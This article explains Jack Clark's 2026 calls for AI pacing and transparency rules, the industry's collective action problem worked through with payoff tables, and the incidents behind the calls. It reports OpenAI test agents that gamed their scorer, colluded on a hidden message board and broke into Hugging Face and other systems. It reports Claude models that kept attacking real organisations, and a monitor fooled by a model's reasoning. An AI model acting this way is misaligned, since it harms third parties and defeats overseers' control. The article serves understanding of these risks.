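# Jack Clark's call for common AI safety standards and robust regulation

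## What did Jack Clark call for in September and October 2026?

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. In September and October 2026, Clark called for slower development of the most capable AI systems and for binding rules on the companies that build them, including Anthropic. He first did so in mid-September, just after a week in which fear of AI had dominated the news. He did so again a month later in Bangkok, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, where he spoke on a panel on 16 October, gave a lecture on 17 October and talked to the IMF's magazine.

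### Clark, Anthropic and some terms

Clark started out as a journalist. In *Import AI 477* (2026), an issue of his newsletter about AI research, he writes that he became obsessed with AI while covering data centres. He left journalism for OpenAI in 2016 and co-founded Anthropic a few years later. The Odd Lots podcast episode *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* gives his current title as head of public benefit. In The Transcript Desk's edited transcript of that episode, the hosts recall an August 2016 message in which Clark, then a Bloomberg reporter, said that AI was more important than anything else.

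Anthropic's models are named Claude, Fable and Mythos. They are examples of frontier AI, a term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and for the few companies that build them. Anthropic's main American rivals are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Customers increasingly use such models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents can therefore act on other people's computers, sometimes in ways nobody asked for. Alignment is the effort to prevent such unrequested actions by making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

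Clark has a particular interest in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up progress by doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. In June 2026, he and Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published a long post on the subject. According to Quartz (2026), they argued that AI was already speeding up AI development, but reserved the phrase "full recursive self-improvement" for a further stage, when systems could design their own successors. They wanted leading developers and governments to have a joint mechanism for slowing or temporarily pausing frontier work. Clark's autumn statements repeated this position.

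The milder version of this idea is usually called pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. In late July, employees of the big AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Clark also signed it.

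### The week of alarm

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that Coxon accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors to the most advanced model than about safety. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at practically everything. Coxon expected that AI systems could soon hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He also said that some of the people developing AI think it could threaten human life before the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

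Coxon, who had seen both companies from the inside, criticizes their priorities. But in the passages Huamani quotes, Coxon doesn't point to a particular model or decision, so outsiders have little to check. Neither company responded immediately. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict.

Better-known people had issued similar warnings for years without this effect. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the difference mostly to what the public had already seen. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (in OpenAI's case, those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models). Safety researchers use the term "warning shot" for an incident that does limited harm but shows that a much worse one is possible. Many people had also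 used agents themselves by then, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

Company heads reacted within days. On Friday 11 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI favoured an industry-wide slowdown coordinated with its rivals. According to Kahn, he also hinted that talks had already begun. The next day Amodei published an essay that called for much the same and promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company. CNA reported in *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) that Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei.

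### "A collective action problem"

In mid-September Clark described slowing AI as a "collective action problem", a situation in which all would gain if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. The phrase fits that week, when the heads of three competing companies endorsed a slowdown within a few days of one another though each still had grounds to keep going. Persuading leaders is not enough if their companies have reason to carry on whatever they believe. Somebody would then have to arrange for all the companies to slow down together, by agreement or by law.

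In his newsletter, *Import AI 473*, Clark reviewed a new research agenda on pacing from a group that included researchers at Harvard, Cambridge and Toronto. The group argues that voluntary steps by single actors will sometimes fall short because incentives differ so much. Semiconductor and cloud companies, for instance, have the most to lose from a slowdown. In those cases the parties have to coordinate, and somebody has to maintain that coordination. Clark commented that some kind of pacing will happen sooner or later, given how powerful the technology is and how messy the politics are, but he thought it was still unclear how precise it would be. Regulators might have precise tools if there is enough preparation, but would otherwise resort to crude ones.

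In the same issue, Clark discussed a paper from RAND, an American policy research institute, that sorts the strategies the United States could follow on the way to superintelligence. He thought current policy was closest to the one RAND calls "acceleration", whose supporters trust markets and competition to produce safety as a by-product of useful AI. He compared this to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. A month later, newspapers from India to Brazil covered his use of a similar comparison, to a car without brakes.

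In the September issue, Clark named the problem and said that preparation mattered, but his comments did not propose terms for an agreement between companies or outline a law.

### The Bangkok panel

In late September, AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement, with President Donald Trump. The administration wanted the industry to police itself, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). This was the policy when Clark joined a panel on AI and the global economy on 16 October.

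Another panellist, the IMF's managing director Kristalina Georgieva, first made the race-car comparison that appeared in the headlines. According to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, Georgieva likened AI to a Formula 1 car that might leave the track, and asked how to put up barriers so that it would not kill people. She said AI companies might be giving humanity its biggest gift, but the gift would be worth less if the car ran people over. Clark replied that the situation was worse, describing it as "Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes in the cars". He added that his children's toys were more tightly regulated than "the literal superintelligence" he worked on at his day job. Folha de S.Paulo's *Executivo da Anthropic compara IA sem regras a carro de corrida* (2026) also reports Clark saying that, because it was unclear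 whether anyone was willing to regulate the industry, the car was roaring around and nobody seemed to want to install a guardrail.

Clark told the audience that Trump was against the idea of regulation and that China was not. Noovo Info's *IA de pointe* (2026) reports that Clark deplored this, a pointed remark from an American executive while the Trump administration is keen to win an AI race against China. But both Noovo Info and Folha de S.Paulo paraphrase the contrast in a single sentence, without quoting Clark directly or mentioning a Chinese rule he admired, so it is safer to read it as a remark about willingness to regulate than as praise for Chinese law.

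Clark said that work on policy frameworks was under way and that the world was now taking the matter seriously. He added that "it cannot only be companies making these decisions", and that negligence would bring some form of chaos. His position differed from Washington's and was closer to Georgieva's. AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026) reports that she supports a mix of industry self-regulation and input from key governments.

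### The Per Jacobsson lecture

The next day Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture, named after a former IMF managing director, to economists, bankers and policymakers, and spent most of it on subjects other than standards and regulation. He said that the singularity had begun, by which he meant that AI was starting to speed up scientific and technical progress so much that people would struggle to keep up. When he published the text two days later, he explained that he had concentrated on how humanity could share in the benefits of AI, given "proper foresight and restraint", and that he would turn to the risks in later issues.

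Clark argued that AI could increase economic growth by expanding research. New ideas drive growth, but they have become harder to find, and countries have needed more and more researchers just to keep up the same rate of discovery. AI could change that, he said, because people can copy a capable system. A country might need ten or fifteen years to train a small cohort of human specialists, but it could put any number of AI researchers to work as soon as it had enough computers to run them. Human scientists would then direct hundreds or thousands of these AI researchers.

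Clark's evidence that AI is ready for this came largely from tests:

- On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers subjects from chemistry to classical literature, the best score rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7% in October 2026.
- On FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 2% in November 2024 to 94%.
- On TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with 49 right. Its score had started lower and went up when the experts who wrote the problems found errors in their own answers.

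He also cited Anthropic's economic modelling, in which US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030. The test results are strong evidence of what the models can do, but the growth figure comes from a scenario that assumes AI can complete a broad range of tasks on its own and that businesses adopt it quickly. Clark admitted that the figure sounded outlandish.

Most of his advice was about investment. Clark said he had spent ten years telling governments to build electricity capacity and data centres, but few had listened. Now he wanted them to build laboratories, robots and scientific equipment, and to clear later bottlenecks, since having many new drug candidates is of little use if only a few can go through trials.

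Near the end of the lecture, Clark asked for "unusual and serious rules for this technology and the companies building it", and said that people would need to develop the technology slowly and deliberately. This is in some tension with the rest of the lecture, because more robots and laboratories would make frontier models more useful and so more profitable, which gives companies another reason to hurry. Clark responded by distinguishing the infrastructure, which countries should start building now, from the AI systems, whose development somebody should pace "or otherwise control", though he did not say who.

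### What Clark asked of companies and of governments

Clark asked companies mainly for self-restraint. ABC Color's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026) reported that on the day of the panel he urged the industry to moderate the pace of AI development and, while there was no common regulation, to develop and share ways of curbing the risks.

The lecture also covered two fields in which Clark did not want AI systems to do science unattended, biology and AI research. In biology he wanted the strictest human oversight and transparency, because the abilities that help find drugs could also help make weapons. He said that laboratories such as Anthropic would have to decide how much oversight to apply when AI systems do AI research, and that they would need to move extremely carefully or people could lose control of the technology.

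Clark's pacing request in Bangkok gave a general direction, but a company would find it hard to act on. He did not say in the lecture at what level of capability a developer should slow down, by how much, or for how long. Clark knew that these were the hard parts. The research agenda he had reviewed in his newsletter includes many such questions, such as who has the authority to decide that a danger point has arrived, who checks that everyone is complying, and how anyone can tell when a slowdown has achieved its purpose. Perhaps a lecture to central bankers was the wrong place to answer them.

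Clark was more specific about what he wanted from governments, though he gave the details in an interview with the IMF's magazine, *F&D*, rather than on the panel. In Bangkok, the magazine's editor-in-chief, Bhatt, asked him whether AI companies should face mandatory regulation. Clark answered that transparency about safety and security practices should be mandatory. Companies would have to disclose how they prevent theft of their technology, how they stop it from breaking out of their systems and creating security vulnerabilities elsewhere, and how they test it for safety. The word "robust", which headlines attached to regulation, is a reporter's. Deccan Chronicle and Noovo Info both use it in a paraphrase of Clark, not in a quotation.

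Clark argued that stricter rules would come later. Disclosure would in time let people trace events in the world to particular companies' practices and see which practices prevent harm, and governments could then write targeted rules. He thought countries could agree on transparency quickly because regulators do not need specific expertise to require it. Several countries also already have AI security institutes, public bodies that could coordinate on building tests.

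That law is modest compared with the talk of Formula 1 at night. Under a duty to disclose, a company could accurately describe poor practices and continue them until the targeted rules arrived. Clark would start with disclosure because governments do not yet know enough to write good specific rules. That seems fair, but in the lecture he had given humanity only "a handful of years" to become wise enough for this technology, and learning from disclosures and then legislating could easily take that long. His answer to Bhatt also doesn't specify which companies the duty would cover, whether the public or only a regulator would see the results, or what would happen to a company that lied.

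AI-driven AI research was the only activity for which Clark suggested specific rules, and he was more tentative about this than about his other proposals. "We will also likely need rules to govern this", he said in the lecture, without elaborating. In June, he and Favaro had cited the same development as a reason to have a way to slow down or pause.

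## What evidence of danger lies behind the call?

Clark cited "warning shots" in the autumn, but he names no incident in the published text of his Bangkok lecture. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his chief executive, Amodei, gives two reasons for slowing down: recursive self-improvement, which he thinks has made AI advance much faster since about the summer, and the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Clark came closest to these cases when he asked that companies disclose how they prevent break-outs.

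### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had set its agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent receives software with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve hidden data, the "flag", which proves that the agent got in. OpenAI wanted to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need, so it left off some of the protections in its customers' versions. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

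Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents rarely gave up. Some found they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that OpenAI used for installing software. On 8 July an agent stuck on its task posted a request for help there, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 had joined and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

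The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without doing the task. That would have been enough, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag. But some agents had read the published description of the test and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some looked for clues at Hugging Face, which might hold data from other runs of the same test.

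On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online. By the next afternoon agents could run their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They gained administrator-level access to several clusters of servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected more credentials. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. An agent had also taken over the workspace of a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Over the following days they broke further into OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster, though none of the intrusions improved their scores.

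Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not learn of its own part in it until 20 July, a day after an alert about odd activity on its network. It went public on 21 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, during training. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents knocked out the software service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed, but the people leading the response didn't know the board had existed.

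OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI also says it improved its monitors with hindsight from the investigation. In July, the company was already monitoring much of its other work, but not these tests.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It quarantined the unreleased model and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

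### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, is Amodei's first choice for an embedded evaluator. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task.

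METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating to cheat. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others persuaded agents that were running low on budget to take risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would help the group learn about the scorer. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. They joined because the cheating research looked useful to everybody and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", as METR puts it.

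A few refused. OpenAI quotes one agent that read about the break-in, called it "clearly unethical" and stayed out.

METR also found that agents had faked output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, though every example METR saw was a small and obvious trial. The agents' reasoning about the fake output concerned the automated scorer, and METR found only rare signs that they intended to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring, but people investigating an incident rely on the same transcripts.

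The investigation is good evidence about one week and much weaker evidence about anything beyond it. OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with METR. The questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR could not rerun the main model to see what changed its behaviour. The transcripts were so long that the team had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". Most of that help came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity under investigation to that model.

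OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important except where the text notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Anthropic's own incidents

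OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three cases among 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

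All four cases began with a human mistake. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environments, which an outside partner had built, were online. The models then did the following:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name and attacked it in four separate runs. It took credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted records. In all four runs its reasoning recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
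- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of computer code. The software stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to enter a database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
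- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the misconfiguration, not to "a model deciding to break out". Anthropic had said much the same in July. It considered the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation.

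By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. With clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model the same computer output without the earlier history, and the copies were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns.

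When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. One of the new monitors, itself an AI system, would have missed the original incident because the model's reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake.

These cases are milder than the one at OpenAI. Each run involved a single agent that stuck to its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or to hide evidence. Still, they make it harder to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's blunder. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic's change of mind is also a reason to be careful with first explanations. The company had the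 transcripts in July but now admits that it accepted the models' stated beliefs too readily. METR has since agreed to investigate all four cases.

### Does cheating spread between agents?

The July attack grew because agents adopted one another's goals. Besides the unreleased model, it involved GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which reproduced one of the exploits and copied some of the private test data. OpenAI found four patterns behind the agents' behaviour. The agents engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. They also persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals.

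In one case, an agent was going to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that its task did not require this, and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. In rare cases, agents that had no tool for contacting others found their own ways to do it. Severe forms, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common over a training run that contributed to the unreleased model. Complex cheating also increased in training, and the training then reinforced it.

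METR's review didn't cover the training, so its report can't confirm this explanation. If OpenAI is right, a company that tests its agents one at a time could conclude that they are honest and then see them behave quite differently in a group. It's unclear how far other companies' models share the habit, because the agents in Anthropic's incidents all worked alone.

### How much is AI speeding up its own development?

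If AI is also accelerating AI research, developers have less time to correct this kind of behaviour before the next, more capable model arrives. As one measure of the acceleration, Clark said in Bangkok that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

Writing code is only part of research, though. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as much. Even if coding took no time at all, the pace would only double, because the other half would take as long as before.

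A post by Thomas Kwa of METR led to an argument about how to interpret Anthropic's code figures. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, the amount of code in the example above could not more than double either. A tenfold rise therefore suggests that researchers now use more code per project, perhaps to try ideas they would once have skipped, and some of that code is probably less valuable. One participant described a similar effect in product development, where code that is easy to produce lets people test more ideas without making each idea more likely to be good. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree among themselves about the modelling.

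Measuring how quickly the models improve is more informative. METR spent 11 weeks on this at Anthropic between August and October, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

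The estimate of "roughly twice" ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are easier for AI than most research. Outsiders also can't check the work in detail, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, that the information could help other developers speed up.

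The public version of Anthropic's August risk report also differs in a small but telling way from the version given to METR, and Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Both versions are defensible, but the public one conveyed more certainty than the company had.

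In Bangkok, Clark recalled years of warnings that AI might eventually be able to build itself, and announced that the moment had arrived. But he then described AI "contributing to its own development", which is a weaker claim because AI could help with research without being able to do it alone.

AI could produce the acceleration that METR measured without having research ideas of its own, by doing more of the labour while people choose what to work on. If people still have to come up with the good ideas, that will limit the acceleration, as the non-coding half of the week does in the example. But nobody knows how long people will be needed for this, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

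There is decent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show that AI can do the research alone. Amodei's statement that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" fits the upper part of METR's range better than the lower part. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

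### From a cheated test to the whole internet

Amodei combines the July attack and the acceleration into a single warning. He worries that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027, counting from mid-September 2026), a swarm like the one in July could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He is warning about what a swarm might be able to do, not forecasting that one will do it, and the essay does not show how he arrived at the dates.

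For the warning to prove right, agents would have to become much better at hacking within a year. They were already good enough in July to find and combine several previously unknown flaws. But they lost their access to Hugging Face once the company cut them off, and the attack had begun to fade a day earlier, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the coordinators that METR identified. The swarm depended on computers that OpenAI was paying for. A persistent botnet would have to survive both the defenders and the loss of its original machines, and the July swarm did not come close to doing that.

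Amodei also assumes that the misalignment stays about as bad as it was while capabilities grow. This is somewhat pessimistic, because the rate of severely harmful actions in the recreated scenario fell from about 80% to about 30% in Anthropic's newer models, and OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. But 30% is still a terrible rate if a company runs thousands of agents, and results from a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

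Someone would also have to run the swarm without adequate supervision. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. A repeat of what happened in July therefore looks less likely inside OpenAI now. But the company expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to be similarly capable soon, and the people who run them may not monitor them at all.

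It is less obvious why a swarm would go after the internet. Everything the agents did in July traces back to a test score. The most worrying detail is OpenAI's report that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Such access is useful for almost any goal, so even an agent with a trivial aim can have a reason to break into one more system. In July this led the agents to a cloud customer, to Hugging Face and back into OpenAI. We can only guess whether it would lead a more capable swarm to millions of computers.

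Sceptics can fairly reply that the incidents did little damage and happened under unusual conditions. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt, and the economic cost was minimal. The companies had told the models to hack something, switched off the usual safeguards and, in some cases, set impossible tasks. Anthropic thinks its own models are unlikely to misbehave this way in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

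The point about odd conditions is weaker than it sounds, because although the conditions are odd for customers, AI companies routinely run such tests on their most capable models before anyone else has access. The low damage is more reassuring, though it is hard to tell how much credit the agents deserve for it. Some held back, either rejecting a plan to email a dataset's owner under false pretences or taking steps to stop the transfer of private data. Most did not, and the attack ended because Hugging Face's defenders intervened and the agents' runs ended.

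One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The evidence from July strongly supports the narrower claim that agents can go far beyond their instructions, and do so together, while the company running them fails to notice for weeks. Whether this could lead to a catastrophe within a year depends mostly on how fast the agents' abilities grow and how much worse they would behave if they had the chance. OpenAI's agreement with METR did not cover the second question.

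## Why would slowing AI be a collective action problem?

Any of the company heads who endorsed a slowdown in September could have slowed his own company without asking the others. Clark's phrase "collective action problem" suggests that they wanted everybody to slow down together because of what each company can expect its rivals to do.

### From one company's choice to the outcome for all

Suppose a company can spend the next three months either on safety work or on training a better model. If it chooses safety, it bears nearly all the losses. Customers may switch to a rival with a stronger model, and some investors and researchers may follow them. Safety work lowers the chance of a serious accident, but most of that benefit goes to others, including competitors and people who have never used AI. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore do less safety work than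 everyone affected would want, even if it has no rivals.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) how rivalry between AI companies could lead to a "race to the bottom" on safety. One company cuts its safety work to gain speed, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut theirs to catch up. They all end up in much the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. They could even cut so much safety work that winning is barely worth it.

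Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't compete by skipping safety work. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. AI companies face weaker pressure from all three. The argument also depends on coming first being worth much more than coming second. Askell and colleagues admit that this may be false, because latecomers can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

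A related idea is free riding. Juvshik's *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* compares careful AI development to a subway that every resident wants but would rather not pay for. He was writing about the open letter of March 2023, which asked companies to stop training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and which nobody could enforce. The comparison somewhat understates the harm, because a company that races can take customers from one that slowed down, while a fare dodger still leaves the other passengers with a train.

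### An example with two companies

Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each either paces or races. The numbers below are invented and represent how much each company's leaders value each outcome, taking into account money, safety and anything else they care about.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

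If A expects B to pace, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing, so it races. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing, so it still races. B faces the same payoffs, so it races too. Each company gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paced.

Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, a term used in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Racing is worth 1 more than pacing whatever the other company does, so even a company that was certain the other would pace would have a reason to race. If A were 90% sure that B would pace, pacing would be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to A, while racing would be worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7.

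Suppose a regulator fines any company it catches racing. If the fine is F and the probability of detection is p, racing costs pF on average. A company that races then gets 4 − pF if its rival paces and 1 − pF if its rival races. Pacing is better in the first case when 3 > 4 − pF and in the second when 0 > 1 − pF. Both conditions reduce to pF > 1.

A regulator that catches half of all violations therefore needs a fine above 2. If it catches only one in ten, the fine has to exceed 10, which is more than a company could gain from any outcome in the table. Very large fines can also exceed what a company can pay, so a regulator that is poor at detection can't always compensate by raising the fine.

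Suppose instead that nobody imposes a fine, but a company that races alone gets 2 rather than 4. The payoff might be lower because its lead would not last, or because its leaders dislike the risk. If B paces, A now gets 3 by pacing and 2 by racing, so it prefers to pace. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing, so it still prefers to race.

A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If q is the probability that B paces, pacing is worth 3q to A, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. The two are equal when q is 50%, and pacing is better when q is higher. If each company thinks the other will probably pace, both will pace, and neither will regret it. But if each thinks the other will probably race, both will race, even though both would have preferred the slowdown.

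This version is called a Stag Hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while any of them could catch a hare alone. The companies mainly need assurance that their rivals will pace too. Published plans, outside inspectors or a visible first step could each raise q above 50%, and once everyone is pacing, no company gains by racing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same inspectors would achieve little by themselves, because a company that knows its rival is pacing still does better by racing. Someone, usually a government, has to make racing less attractive than pacing.

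In practice, a company can't see its rivals' payoffs. It may be willing to slow down if the others do, but if it believes that one of them would race regardless, it will race too. With several companies, one rival that nobody trusts can be enough to keep them all racing.

### How Clark and Favaro put it

In June, Clark and Favaro argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that a slowdown would probably be good if it could work, because it would give people more time to deal with the coming effects of AI. But a slowdown that only helped the least careful developers catch up could make everyone less safe. A real pause would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

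They then wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a company that carries on while the others pause could take the lead. In terms of the example, the lone racer's payoff is the highest in the table, and the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Yet Clark and Favaro also wrote that, if there were systems for checking compliance, they expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would not do that, since it would gain most by racing while the others slowed down. The promise makes sense only if Anthropic prefers a joint slowdown to a lead of its own, as in a Stag Hunt. So Clark and Favaro attribute Stag Hunt payoffs to Anthropic but worry that someone else has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

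This may be correct, but every company could say the same about itself. "Expect" is also weaker than "commit", and the promise depends on checks that did not exist in June.

Clark gave the public a simpler version when he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. MyJoyOnline, which carried the BBC's report, notes that he did not explain how anyone could build a brake. He also compared AI with the early oil industry, where society responded to the oil barons with rules that meant people "didn't have to worry about the personalities" of those in charge. The comparison suits his argument because, if incentives cause the race, replacing the chief executives with more careful ones would not end it.

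In a longer radio interview later that month, the BBC's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), Clark said the brake might let people keep getting the benefits of AI in fields such as biology and medical research while they took "a pause on AI research" to absorb the changes in society. He was asking for the option to pause and did not say that it was time to do so.

The brake metaphor is incomplete because a car has a single driver, while the AI industry has many companies. Each company can stop training models whenever it likes, but the industry has no way to slow them all at once.

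### The employees' statement

At the end of July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made the same point in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society might need more time, but every company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

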